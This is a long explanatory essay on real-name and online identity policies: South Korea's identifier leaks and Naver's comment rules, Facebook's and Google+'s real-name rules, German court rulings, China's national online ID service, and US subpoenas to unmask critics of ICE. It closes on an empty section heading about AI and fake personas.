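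Later that month the regulator brought forward to January 2027 the requirement that companies store registration numbers and CIs separately, according to 최 (2026), in *방미통위, 주민번호·연계정보 분리 조기 시행… 내년 1월부터*. A thief who breaks into one database should then no longer get both. The change doesn't protect people whose CIs criminals already have.

Another leak followed within weeks. Shinhan Bank found that outsiders had obtained data on about 25,000 customers through a lookup service for loan agents. 박 (2026), in *김종철 방미통위원장, 신한은행 CI 유출에 "갱신 제도 추진"*, reports that the data included only 97 CIs and 66 registration numbers. Even so, the regulator's chairman, Kim Jong-cheol, announced on 8 October that he was preparing a system for renewing CIs, either regularly or after a leak.

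People who tried to protect themselves in the meantime had little success. *유출된 CI 갱신 요구권 보장해야* (서, 2026) covers a parliamentary hearing four days later, where opposition lawmaker Kim Sun-min counted seven organisations that had leaked CIs within a year. She said that leak victims had asked six companies to stop using their CIs. Most of the companies refused or suggested closing the account, and one shopping platform removed the customer without replying. Another offered to reset the identity data and keep the account open, so the refusals were not technically necessary. Six companies are a small sample, and Kim was arguing for a right to renewal. Still, in these cases the companies had chosen the identifier, and the customers either remained exposed or lost their accounts.

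### Naver's public comment histories

After the singer and actress Sulli killed herself following prolonged online bullying, seven in ten Koreans supported real names for online comments, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Calls to Ban Anonymous Online Comments Contradict Court Precedent*. Naver instead let commenters keep their pseudonyms but made their comment histories public. From 19 March 2020, any reader could click on a commenter's partly hidden ID and see that account's earlier news comments, other users' reactions to recent ones, and how many comments the account had deleted.

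Researchers tested the change with news videos that broadcasters had posted on both Naver and YouTube, where readers could not see such histories. They compared comments from November 2019 to January 2020 with those from April to June 2020, using 3,131 videos from each platform and about 1.7 million comments. They used YouTube's change over that time to estimate what would have happened on Naver anyway. They classed each comment as positive or not with a language model trained on Korean text, and the positive share on Naver rose by about a quarter relative to YouTube. They used a second model to detect hatred by topic. Relative to YouTube, hatred fell in all six topics for which the researchers gave figures, most between generations and least about sexual orientation.

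This design is better than a simple before-and-after count because both sites carried the same videos. But the later months included the first wave of Covid-19 and a general election, and the two audiences may have reacted differently to them. Naver also changed its comment rules often, and the researchers chose their dates partly to avoid overlap with its other measures. The first result measures mood more than politeness, since a polite objection to a policy is not a positive comment. The second is closer to what Naver wanted to reduce.

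Public comment histories can expose people who rely on pseudonyms. A neighbour might work out who wrote a comment about a hospital by reading the same person's comments about a school and a town. Naver announced the change one day ahead, which left little time to delete old comments. Naver did not have to collect any new identity data, but the people affected had to worry that other readers would recognise them. The researchers did not measure how many people stopped commenting for this reason.

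### Suspected trolls on Naver

Readers still can't tell from any of this whether a commenter is sincere. For *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the South Korean science university KAIST and a Max Planck institute in Germany searched Naver's news comments for foreign influence campaigns. They started with 70 accounts that a South Korean security institute had named as foreign actors in 2024. They collected comments from accounts connected to these 70, and every comment under the 262,875 articles on which the 70 had commented. This gave them about 112 million comments from 4 million users, posted between 2006 and 2025.

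Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 1,500 comments by the writer's likely origin, the country discussed, and whether the comment praised or condemned someone in moral terms. They counted a comment as suspected trolling if the writer seemed to be in one particular neighbouring state, which the paper doesn't name, and the message suited that state's interests. Such a message might praise that state or condemn South Korea, the United States or Japan. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these labels, used it to label about 50,000 more comments, and trained a smaller model on the results to label the rest. They found 23,998 suspected accounts, or about 0.6% of the total.

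Most comments from these accounts were condemnations, not praise for a foreign country, and condemnations drew more engagement from readers. The condemnations that drew the most engagement usually attacked South Korean politicians, on both the left and the right. The number of troll-like users rose around elections and diplomatic disputes.

Kim and colleagues call the accounts "suspected" because a model flagged them and nobody checked each one by hand. The human labellers agreed almost perfectly about origin, but mainly because Naver's data showed each comment's region. Someone in the neighbouring state who writes imperfect Korean and sincerely dislikes South Korea's president could fit the definition, and a professional who hides their location could escape it. More than half of the labelled sample came from the 70 known trolls, so a model that is accurate on that sample could still produce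 many false alarms among millions of ordinary users. The researchers reduced this risk by judging each account on all its comments together.

If most of the flags are right, Naver's phone check did not keep these accounts out. A stricter limit of one account per person would have helped only partly. The 70 known accounts wrote an average of 5,091 comments each, which led the researchers to suspect automation. One person could automate a single account to post as much. A site can slow such an account by limiting how often it posts, without learning anything about its owner.

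At a parliamentary hearing on 7 October 2026, the lawmaker Choi Min-hee cited the analysis and asked Naver whether it could remove comments altogether. *최민희 "댓글 없애면 안 되나"* (정, 2026) reports that Naver's chief data and content officer, Kim Kwang-hyun, shared her concern but said that comments also let people exchange views. Naver had just asked the police to investigate abnormal traffic in film reviews, where it had found automated manipulation. Removing comments would stop the trolls, but it would also prevent everyone else from writing or reading comments.

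### New penalties and a staff board

Parliament had meanwhile chosen heavier penalties. It amended the Network Act, which had contained the real-name rule, and the changes took effect on 7 July 2026. Lawmakers were responding to complaints that victims of false information could rarely identify its authors or win damages, according to *허위조작정보 규제 7일 시행…플랫폼 업계, 자율규제 체계 정비 마쳐* (최, 2026). Someone who spreads false or manipulated information deliberately or through gross negligence can now owe up to five times the damage it caused. The regulator can also fine people up to 1 billion won for repeating what a court has found to be illegal or false, but only if they earn money from their posts and have a large audience, such as 100,000 subscribers. Platforms with a million or more daily users must adopt policies against false information, while private chats are exempt.

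None of these provisions requires people to prove who they are before they post. They follow the approach the judges preferred in 2012, which was to punish offenders afterwards instead of checking everyone. But higher damages are of little use to a victim who cannot find the author, so they may increase demand for tracing. They also give cautious people another reason to keep quiet. The government answers that the law does not cover opinions, criticism or political claims, but people still disagree about how to decide what is false.

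Samsung Electronics cited the new law as one reason for ending anonymity on NOW Talk, a board where its employees discuss company policy. Every new post and comment there has carried its author's name since 18 August 2026 (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 사내게시판 '나우톡' 실명제로 전환*). The company said that some employees had used anonymity to attack colleagues and spread unverified claims, and the labour ministry had told it to do more about workplace bullying. The change may well help colleagues who were targets of such posts.

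Samsung's rule goes further than the one the court struck down, because it shows the author's name to every reader, including the author's manager. An employee who criticises a pay decision on the board can now be identified by the people who made it. Samsung did not add names to older posts, so their authors stayed anonymous to colleagues.

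## Real-name policies at Google and Facebook, 2011–2022

Samsung could put a name beside every post on its staff board because it already knew who its employees were. Facebook and Google, which opened the social network Google+ in 2011, also wanted readers to see people's real names, but they had no list of the public to check those names against. Facebook relied mostly on users to report one another for using false names.

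### How the rule worked at Facebook

Facebook didn't ask for proof of identity when someone opened an account. Its sign-up form rejected names with too many words or capital letters but accepted invented names that looked ordinary. According to the Nameless Coalition (2015), an alliance of civil-rights and digital-rights groups that opposed the real-name policy, users could report a name as fake without giving evidence and could file as many reports as they liked. The coalition said Facebook then gave the account's owner ten days to send documents, and anyone who missed the deadline could no longer use the account or download anything from it.

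By 2015 Facebook also accepted non-government documents, such as a library card, a utility bill or the address label from a magazine. But a library card usually has the same name on it as a passport, so it is little help to someone whose friends call them something else. The coalition noted that in many countries such cards also carry a national identity number. EFF, a US digital-rights group, said the rule affected undocumented immigrants, among others.

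Checking only reported names was cheap for Facebook and spared most users a check. People had to produce documents if their names looked odd, or if a former partner, a rival or a government wanted them off the site. A fake account with a common name was fairly safe from checks as long as it annoyed nobody. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* cites Facebook's 2012 estimate that about 8.7% of its accounts were fake.

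Caragliano also describes how hostile governments used the rule. An official who discovered that an activist ran a page under a pseudonym could report it to get it removed. On the day of Egypt's parliamentary election in November 2010, Facebook removed "We are all Khaled Said", a page named after an Egyptian whom police had killed, because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page had more than 400,000 followers and was asking them to document election fraud. Caragliano doesn't say whether anyone had reported it. Facebook restored the page after someone in the United States stood in as administrator.

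### Google+, 2011–2014

Google started suspending accounts within days of opening Google+ to testers, and suspended many more on 22 July 2011, according to Anarchaserver's *Google+ real name policy debate*, a copy of a wiki page about the dispute. To fight spam and fake profiles, Google's community standards asked people to use the name that friends, family or co-workers usually called them. The page argues that spammers would just pick names that looked real.

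Google's real-name policy caused trouble for real people. Southern, who wrote about Google+ for a trade site, had to prove that "Southern" was a genuine surname because Google didn't recognise it. Techdirt's *Years Later, Google Finally Dumps Its Ill-Advised Real Names Policy* (2014) mentions accounts from people hiding from stalkers or death threats, and from transgender people who had not come out at work.

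Google first changed its procedure, promising to show users how to edit a name that broke the rule (IAPP, 2011). Later it let new users choose any name, but only if they already had an "established identity" under it. Stray, in *What does Google gain by not letting me use any name*, called this standard impossibly vague. The standard would favor a blogger with a following over a person who needed a new name because a stalker knew the old one.

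Google said in 2012 that only 0.1% of users had appealed over a name, and that 60% of those wanted to add a nickname (Hartzer, 2014, *Google Drops Real Name Policy*). That leaves 400 other appeals per million users. But the figure excludes people who gave up without appealing or stayed away because of the rule.

Google dropped all restrictions on Google+ names on 15 July 2014. It still credited the rule with creating "a community made up of real people", but AFP's *Google+ abandons need to use real names* (2014) reports that it also admitted the rule had excluded others and apologised. The Register (2014) reported that Yonatan Zunger, the network's chief architect, told worried users the change was safe partly because Google had become good at dealing with trolls. In other words, Google could now police accounts by their behaviour instead of their owners' names.

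### Facebook's suspensions

Two months later, Facebook suspended several hundred accounts belonging to drag performers and other LGBT people. After a meeting at the company, the performer Sister Roma wrote that Facebook had acknowledged that other users were targeting these profiles, in an account reproduced in Snopes' *Drag Queens Facebook Ban* (2014). In what she called "a completely hollow gesture", Facebook restored the profiles but gave their owners two weeks to confirm their identity, switch to a legal name or move to a fan page.

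On 1 October Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, apologised in a statement printed in Metro Weekly's *Facebook offers apology to drag community for “real name” and identification policy*. He said that one person had reported all of these accounts. Staff hadn't noticed because Facebook received several hundred thousand fake-name reports a week. Cox said that 99% of those reports concerned impersonators, bullies, scammers and other "bad actors". Even if that is right, 300,000 reports a week would include 3,000 against people who were none of these.

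Cox added that Facebook had never required legal names, only the "authentic name" a person uses in real life. That is hard to reconcile with the choice Facebook had just given the performers. Caragliano had earlier described the rule as requiring the name on a user's credit card or student ID.

Native Americans were also still losing accounts in February 2015 because their names looked invented. Dana Lone Hill, who is Lakota, had to send in documents and wait a week. Lance Brown Eyes, who is Oglala, proved his name but got his account back under the name "Lance Brown".

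Users who ignored Facebook's request for ID lost their accounts, but many transgender people had documents that showed a name they no longer used. The coalition reported that Facebook had sometimes accepted a user's government ID and then restored the account under the name on it instead of the user's pseudonym. This exposed people to abusive former partners and political attackers.

In Vietnam, people reported journalists and human-rights activists in large numbers and forced them to give up their pen names. Sophos (2015) describes one of them, a mother who had used her account mainly to campaign for the release of her two imprisoned sons.

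### The changes of December 2015

The Nameless Coalition had about 80 members when it wrote to Facebook on 5 October 2015. It wanted Facebook to abolish its real-name rule, and asked for five changes in the meantime. Schultz (2015) replied for Facebook on 30 October, keeping the rule but promising improvements. In *Community Support FYI*, Osofsky and Gage (2015) announced the first tests in December, only for some users in the United States.

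| What the coalition asked for | What Facebook offered | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms for people in danger | A form for explaining a "special circumstance" | The rule itself |
| Evidence from people who report names | Extra questions about the reason for a report | No penalty for malicious reports |
| Confirmation without government ID | A longer list of private documents | Many of these show a legal name |
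| Safer handling of documents | Encrypted storage, with staff losing access after 30 days | No extra encryption for sending documents |
| A proper appeal | Seven days' access while confirming a name, and more personal help | No promise of a second review |

The extra questions dealt with the easiest abuse. Someone who wanted to report several hundred strangers now had to give a reason for each, though the same text could be pasted every time. The week of access also meant that people no longer had to lose access immediately after a false report.

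People who needed a pseudonym gained much less. EFF pointed out that a dissident would have to tell Facebook why they were in danger, which could put them in more danger if Facebook shared the details with the government concerned. The exemption that Scalia favoured for frightened pamphleteers has the same weakness. EFF also thought Facebook was wrong to ask for the name that a person's friends and relatives use, because some people are hiding from those friends and relatives.

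Schultz suggested that activists could use Facebook Pages, which let people publish without showing who runs them. But EFF noted in its response to his letter that Pages couldn't join groups or send friend requests. Many abuse survivors and transgender people used Facebook mainly for private support groups, so a Page couldn't replace a personal profile for them.

### Whether real names make people behave better

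Facebook defended the policy mainly on safety grounds. Schultz wrote that people are more accountable under a name others know, and that a false name makes it easier to bully or scam someone. He had seen people use fake accounts to bully LGBT users, so some of the people the rule was hurting also had reason to want fake accounts removed. Facebook also had a commercial motive. AP (2014) reported that real names helped it target advertising.

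Schultz's best figure was that people using names other than their own were eight times as likely to commit abuse as the rest of Facebook's users. But it came from profiles that other users had reported and whose owners Facebook had then asked to verify their names. Because people are more likely to report someone who is bothering them, drawing the sample from reported profiles can produce such a gap on its own.

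Suppose 1% of users are abusive, whether or not they use their real names. Among 10,000 people with false names, 100 are abusive and 9,900 are harmless. If other users report half of the abusers and 1% of the rest, Facebook's reviewers see 50 abusers and 99 harmless people. About a third of the reported group is abusive, compared with 1% of everyone else, even though people with false names are no more likely to be abusive. The real gap may be large, since scammers have an obvious reason to use false names, but we can't work out how large from Schultz's figure.

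*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) tested whether anonymity was linked to aggression in comments on openPetition, a German petition site. It covered 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from 2010 to 2013. Signers had to give the site their name and address but could hide their name from other readers, and 29.2% of commenters did. The study measured aggression with a list of 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust, and about a fifth of the comments contained at least one.

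Commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive. The researchers scored each comment by the logarithm of one plus the number of listed words it contained. After adjusting for comment length and other differences, the score was 0.02 lower for people who hid their names. The result was the same when they compared only people commenting on the same petition. They suggest that people who insult a politician or a company often think they are defending a moral rule, so they have little reason to hide, and a name makes their criticism more credible. The gap was indeed wider when a petition was controversial or the press had reported a scandal.

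The effect is small, and people chose whether to hide their names. More cautious people may have both hidden their names and sworn less, so the study can't show what would happen if a site required everyone to show their names. Only 4% of the petitions targeted an individual, so they are a poor guide to the bullying of private people. The site also knew who everyone was, as in South Korea, where putting names on file had at most a modest effect on abuse. The study is therefore evidence against expecting visible names to keep people polite, but it provides little evidence about people whom nobody can trace.

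*Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) compares three sets of commenting rules at the news site Huffington Post, using more than 45 million comments from January 2013 to early 2015. At first, anyone could comment under any username, and trolls ran many accounts. From December 2013, new users had to confirm their accounts through Facebook but could still appear under a pseudonym. From June 2014, comments ran on Facebook's own system and showed the writer's Facebook name and picture.

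Moore and colleagues measured "cognitive complexity", a rough sign that a writer is giving reasons and weighing different sides. A comment scored higher for long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps", and lower for negations and words of certainty such as "absolutely". To check that any change didn't simply come from trolls leaving, they followed 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, using the model

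CC = β₀ + β₁R + β₂M + β₃RM + e

CC is the complexity score, R is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and M is the time from the change. The estimated immediate jump, β₁, was 0.24. For comparison, an earlier study found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. Complexity fell again when the site moved to Facebook names.

The first result supports lasting pseudonyms. Moore and colleagues argue that people take more care when they can't easily discard a bad reputation, even if nobody knows their legal name. But they had no comparison site and don't know whether the moderators changed their methods at the same time.

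The second result is weaker evidence against real names. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through that change, all of whom already used their Facebook picture on the Huffington Post. Many of them were probably recognisable before June 2014, so losing a pseudonym may not explain why their comments became simpler. Moore and colleagues suggest instead that people were now writing partly for their Facebook friends.

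Complexity is also different from civility, since a person can give careful reasons for a cruel opinion. Moore and colleagues cite several studies that measured civility and found anonymous comments ruder. One compared the Washington Post's website, which allowed anonymity, with its Facebook page, though the two attract different people. The studies still give Facebook's argument some support.

The Huffington Post's pseudonym system also depended on Facebook's records, which helped weed out fake accounts. The number of people commenting fell sharply after 2013. Moore and colleagues see this as a sign of success against fake accounts and banned users, but some of those who left may have been real people who had no Facebook account or didn't want to connect one to their political comments.

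### The German rulings of 2022

Facebook's rule also conflicted with a German law that required online services to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym, where this was reasonable for the company. In early 2018 Facebook told two German users that they couldn't keep accounts under false names, and both sued. A Munich appeal court ruled against them in December 2020. According to a summary of one case in Gesetze Bayern (2020), Bavaria's online law collection, judges must weigh the company's interests against the user's right to control personal information. BDK's *OLG München urteilt in zwei Verfahren in Sachen Klarnamen bei Facebook* (2020) reports that the court thought a real-name rule could deter illegal behaviour, because "general life experience" showed that people are less inhibited under a pseudonym. The court didn't need to rely on studies like those above, which give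 a less certain answer.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned both decisions on 27 January 2022. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Loses German Top Court Case Over Fake-Name Accounts* (2022), the court held that the law at the time allowed users to show a false name as long as Facebook knew their real one. As in South Korea, this hid users' real names from other users but not necessarily from the police.

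The rulings also did not cover people who joined Facebook after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, because the court applied the earlier law. The notice in Betriebs-Berater (2022) is headed "nach alter Rechtslage" ("under the old law"). The Munich court had already concluded that EU lawmakers deliberately left a duty to allow pseudonyms out of the regulation, according to the summary of the other case in Gesetze Bayern (2020).

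Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the legal framework behind the ruling outdated and gave no sign of dropping its real-name rule. "Facebook is a platform where people connect under their real names," its spokeswoman told Bloomberg.

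## Governments and the names behind accounts: China and the United States, 2012–2026

Germany's highest civil court allowed pseudonyms on Facebook, but they give little protection against a government, which can order the company to hand over the names behind them. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities have made internet companies collect users' names, and a state service now does some of the checking. The United States has no general rule like this, but since 2025 its immigration authorities have repeatedly demanded that companies identify anonymous critics.

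### Registration on Weibo, 2011–2015

From 2009, Chinese cities told internet companies to collect the real names of people who used bulletin boards, chat services and online games. *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), an analysis by CHRD, a network of Chinese rights activists, and ARTICLE 19, an international free-speech group, starts from these orders.

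The best-known early rule covered microblogs, or weibo, which resemble Twitter. On 16 December 2011, Beijing's city government ordered the services based there, including Sina's Weibo, to register users' real names before letting them post, according to *Beijing orders microbloggers to register real names* (Jackson, 2011). Shanghai and the province of Guangdong adopted similar rules. Users had until 16 March 2012 to comply or lose the ability to post. Sina alone had 300 million registered accounts. As in South Korea, users gave their names to the company, not to readers. At the end of 2012, the national legislature's standing committee extended identity checks to anyone posting online, opening a phone line or getting internet access.

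The companies did not check everyone by the deadline. *Death by censorship* (Sieren, 2015), a column for the German broadcaster DW, reported that Weibo users would have to register their real names from the following Monday. This new order suggests that the government's order from three years earlier had not worked.

### How registration changed posting

Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) collected 111 million microblog posts from January to June 2012, so the registration deadline fell near the middle of their data. They compared posts that censors had removed with posts by the same people that had stayed up, so that differences between writers would not distort the comparison. This produced a list of words that distinguished the two kinds of post, including puns and soundalikes users had invented to evade the censors. They then used the same design to examine what people wrote as registration came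 in, and concluded that the policy might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects.

The effect of registration is hard to isolate. The day before the deadline, the Communist Party announced that it had removed Bo Xilai, one of China's most prominent politicians, as its chief in Chongqing. The scandal gave people more to say about politics and censors more to delete. Many users also hadn't registered, so the study may have picked up a reaction to the announcement of the registration rule more than to the check itself.

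Phelim Kine of Human Rights Watch expected the registration rule to affect mainly people whom the authorities had not yet noticed. In Global Issues' *You Name It, We Lost It* (2012), he pointed out that it made no difference to famous critics such as the artist Ai Weiwei, because officials already knew who they were. He worried that ordinary people with something to disclose might now keep it to themselves. Liu Wenbing, an IT worker interviewed for the same article, planned to leave Weibo for Twitter, which China blocks but many people reach anyway. A count of Weibo posts would not distinguish users like Liu from those who stopped posting altogether.

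There is also evidence that registration can improve what people write. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares China's two most popular investment forums, which introduced real-name checks at different times. After one forum began checking, its information improved relative to the other's. The improvement came from people who stayed on the forum, mainly its most active users, who became more careful about what they posted. The researchers found no sign that self-censorship had lowered the quality of information from anyone else.

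This study is better evidence of an effect than the Weibo study because it used a second forum for comparison, but it provides little evidence about political speech. People can get into trouble for posting a false rumour about a company or a true report about a corrupt official. A stock forum improves when people stop posting the rumours, but the public loses information if it never sees the report.

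### From the 2017 law to displayed names

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, put real-name registration into a national statute. According to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the law did not specify exactly what information users had to provide. Sites therefore set their own requirements, and each built up its own identity records. Some asked for a name and phone number, others for an identity number, and Huawei's cloud software also asked for a face scan.

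In October 2023 Weibo, WeChat, Douyin and other large platforms announced that they would show readers the legal names of users who had more than 500,000 followers and wrote about subjects such as politics and finance. Officials could already identify these users, so the new risk came from readers. A financial commentator who had used a pen name for years now had to worry about hostile strangers.

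### The national online identity service

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, had been working on a single identity check since at least 2015, when it filed a patent for one. It put a pilot app in Apple's app store in June 2023, and it and the internet regulator published draft rules in July 2024. The final rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) ("Measures for the National Online Identity Authentication Public Service"), took effect on 15 July 2025.

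A user registers in the app with an official identity document and a face scan. The service issues a network number, a string of letters and digits that corresponds to the person's legal identity without displaying it. It also issues a network certificate, a digital credential that carries the number. When a participating site has to verify the user, the user can present these instead of a name and identity number. The state service checks them and tells the site whether the person passed.

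The site may not then ask for the user's identity details unless another law requires them or the user agrees. If a law requires the site to keep details from an identity document, the service can supply the minimum needed, with the user's consent. The service can also give a site information about a user's age to help it follow rules on children and older people.

| | Registration with each site | Registration through the state service |
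|---|---|---|
| What the site usually holds | A phone number, name, identity number or face scan | The result of the check |
| What the police ministry can learn directly | Little about a person's accounts until it asks the site | Which participating sites have checked the person |
| What officials can cut off at once | One account on one site | A credential that many sites accept |

The second column of this comparison follows from how the service works, which outsiders can't inspect. Shane Yi, a researcher at CHRD, complained that the government had not explained how it built the system or what would prevent misuse. The Measures also don't specify whether a person has the same number everywhere. The 2024 draft matched numbers to identities one to one, while the final version only requires the number to correspond to an identity. If several sites could see the same number, they could match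 their records about its owner, as Korean companies can with the CI.

CHRD and ARTICLE 19 argue that people who use the service give the government access to their "entire digital trail". That claim goes further than the rules show. A check requires information about who is registering with which site, but not about what they write there. The police could still use the service's records to decide which sites to ask about a person.

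### The privacy argument and its critics

Officials present the service as protection from companies. In its explanation of the 2024 draft, the ministry says platforms had been using the real-name rules to justify collecting and keeping more personal information than they needed. The complaint is fair. Hackers extracted the details of more than 500 million people through Weibo in 2020, according to China Media Project, and sellers on the messaging app Telegram trade in such data.

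Lin Wei, the president of a law university in Chongqing, wrote that 67 sites and apps using the service were collecting 89% less personal information, according to *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025). The police ministry reportedly published his article. The figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear how he counted, and deleting ten trivial fields from a form is not equivalent to deleting one identity number. The figure also covers only what the companies collect, not what the state holds.

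Critics answer that the data has moved to a more powerful holder. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing, told Lemos that officials were "just switching the holder of data". Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued that the change came too late to protect much, because people had already given their details to hundreds of sites. The police have had leaks too, including in 2022, when hackers took data from Shanghai's police database.

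The Measures limit what the state itself may do with users' data. The service may collect only what it needs for authentication, and it needs separate consent to use the data for anything else unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. It must delete the data when a user asks or the law requires. It must also tell people how it will handle their data, unless the law requires secrecy or exempts it from telling them. The internet regulator and the police ministry enforce these rules, so the ministry helps oversee its own service.

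Yi also warned that officials could erase someone's "entire online existence" by revoking their certificate. At present, revoking it wouldn't do that, because using the service is voluntary and sites must offer equal service to people who verify themselves by other means. In May 2025 CGTN's *Millions of Chinese use cyberspace IDs to protect online privacy* (2025) put the number of people with activated IDs at 6 million, about half a percent of China's 1.1 billion internet users. Yi's warning depends on the other options disappearing, which could happen without a change in the law if sites found it easier to support only one kind of check and nobody made them keep the others.

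### Punishment after identification

Chinese authorities quickly silenced some critics of the service. After Lao posted her objections in 2024, Weibo suspended her account and strangers harassed her. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 report that a philosophy professor permanently lost his account after writing a critical essay, and that Weibo blocked searches for phrases such as "national Internet ID". These cases show how the authorities treat dissent, but not how much registration adds to their ability to suppress it, because the professors' identities were already known.

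In 2004 the journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the propaganda authorities' instructions about the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced him to ten years in prison. The verdict listed account information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary among the evidence. A network address and a time linked the message to a connection at his newspaper's office, so identifying him did not require a file of legal names.

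CHRD and ARTICLE 19 say that the authorities have often prosecuted activists for what they wrote online, but they don't trace any of those prosecutions to a registration file. The effect of the real-name rules is therefore uncertain, because police rarely explain how they found someone and people who stopped writing don't appear among those prosecuted.

*网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, a draft law on cybercrime from January 2026, would make Chinese citizens abroad liable for violations that harm national security or the public interest. The police ministry would lead enforcement. Chinese citizens abroad can already register for a network number with their passports, and anyone who does so to use a Chinese app gives the ministry a record of it.

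### US demands for the names behind accounts

American immigration authorities were already asking companies for users' data before 2025. From 2018 to 2020, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people, sent Google, Meta and Twitter almost 500 administrative subpoenas, according to EFF. ICE officials can issue these subpoenas without a judge's approval, but the agency has to ask a court to enforce them if a company refuses.

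The practice drew more attention when the agency's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), used it against critics of its deportation campaign. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in February that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord had received hundreds of such subpoenas in the preceding months, seeking the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the requests.

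Several of the demands relied on a customs law. As EFF explains in a legal complaint, the law lets officials obtain records to work out the duties and taxes owed on imported goods. The accounts had no obvious connection with imports.

Blocking such a demand could depend on the user going to court. In September 2025 ICE asked Meta to identify the people behind Facebook and Instagram accounts that tracked immigration enforcement in Pennsylvania. Meta told ICE privately that the agency had no legal authority to demand the records. But according to EFF, Meta then told the users that it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the government withdrew the demands in January 2026.

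A retired man in Philadelphia sent a government lawyer a polite email asking him to apply "principles of common sense and decency" to an immigrant's case. The department subpoenaed Google for the man's data, then withdrew the subpoena after he challenged it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). When he dropped his challenge, he noted that nobody had promised to leave him alone in future.

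By August 2026, EFF had listed 15 sets of demands made to technology companies since the start of 2025. The department had withdrawn ten, though prosecutors had replaced two of those with another kind of subpoena. Companies had handed over data in three cases, and two remained unresolved. The list probably overstates how often resistance succeeded, because EFF usually learns of a demand when a user fights it or a company discloses it. Cases where a company quietly complied are likely to be missing.

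### The move to grand juries

The government turned to a stronger tool, the grand jury, which is a panel of citizens that decides whether prosecutors may bring charges. Prosecutors can issue subpoenas in the grand jury's name without a judge's approval, and secrecy rules cover much of the process that follows. A company that ignores a subpoena can be fined, and its staff can be jailed.

One of these subpoenas concerned a Reddit user who had criticised ICE. The user's lawyer, Lauren Regan, suspected that the government was interested in a post about the officer who shot Renee Good, a protester in Minneapolis, and about where that officer had lived. In March 2026 the department withdrew its customs summons after Regan's group challenged it in court. Within days, prosecutors in Washington obtained a grand jury subpoena for much the same data. The Intercept (2026) reported that Reddit had until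 14 April to answer.

X received one too, about a user who had joked about donating to the same officer and included an address found elsewhere on social media. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* (2026), prosecutors wanted names, addresses and banking information. They told the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office. Neither user knew what crime the prosecutors were investigating.

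Not knowing the crime makes these subpoenas hard to fight. As Just Security explains, courts presume that a grand jury subpoena is reasonable, and an objector must show there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records are relevant to the investigation. In June the chief judge of the federal court in Washington, James Boasberg, refused to cancel the Reddit subpoena, according to *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (2026), published by Regan's group, the Civil Liberties Defense Center. Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026) reports that the case was on appeal in October.

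The ACLU has since challenged the practice as a whole. On 16 November, it filed a class action on behalf of four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X over an inquiry that prosecutors call "Investigation 18". The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) counts at least 35 subpoenas and suggests there are many more. The users argue that the government is investigating in bad faith to gather information about dissenters and retaliate against them.

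ICE denies trying to suppress speech. It told Robinson that it investigates all credible threats to its staff and their families while respecting civil liberties (*Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, 2026). Threats are a legitimate reason to identify someone, and a post that gives an officer's address can put a household in danger even if its author meant it as a joke. In the other posts, one of the four users wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting in New York, and another, a college student, swore at the department and the president, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). The student's post is hard to read as a threat. The government has until 14 December to reply, and the judge will hear arguments on 6 January 2027.

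### Records and promises

An American user in this position has protections that a Chinese user lacks. Companies often warn users, lawyers can contest the demand, and newspapers can report it. The department backed down several times because of these protections. But they depended on the user being warned in time and finding a lawyer who would work for free, and prosecutors avoided some of them by using a different kind of subpoena.

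One company's refusal also does little good if another company has the records. In April 2026 Google objected to a customs summons about YouTube accounts that had reported on a protest at a Minnesota church, including journalist Georgia Fort's. T-Mobile received a summons about Fort and others nine days after the date of the Google summons. According to EFF's list, T-Mobile disclosed data the same day.

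A subpoena can therefore reveal only what companies have stored. When ICE asked Google about two phone numbers in 2020, it received a full name, an email address and a month of call logs, according to Just Futures Law, a legal group that works with immigrants. The logs also exposed everyone who had called or texted those numbers. Twitter supplied an email address, a phone number and network addresses for another account. Both companies had collected this information even though no real-name rule required it.

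Reddit promises to disclose "only the minimum required" when the law compels it. The Chinese Measures bar the identity service from using its data for other purposes unless the law provides otherwise. The two countries' courts are very different, but a legal order can override both commitments. If Reddit confirmed that a user was human without learning the user's name, the check would add no name for a prosecutor to demand. But if it kept a scan of a driving licence, as it may have to for some age checks, a single subpoena could produce the user's name, photograph and home address.

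That protection could also shield somebody who really was threatening an officer's children, because the missing record might have led police to them. It is also incomplete. If even the issuer could not trace a credential, the check would not identify anyone, but the site might still have the user's network address, the kind of record that identified Shi Tao.

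## How AI lowered the price of a fake person, 2017–2026

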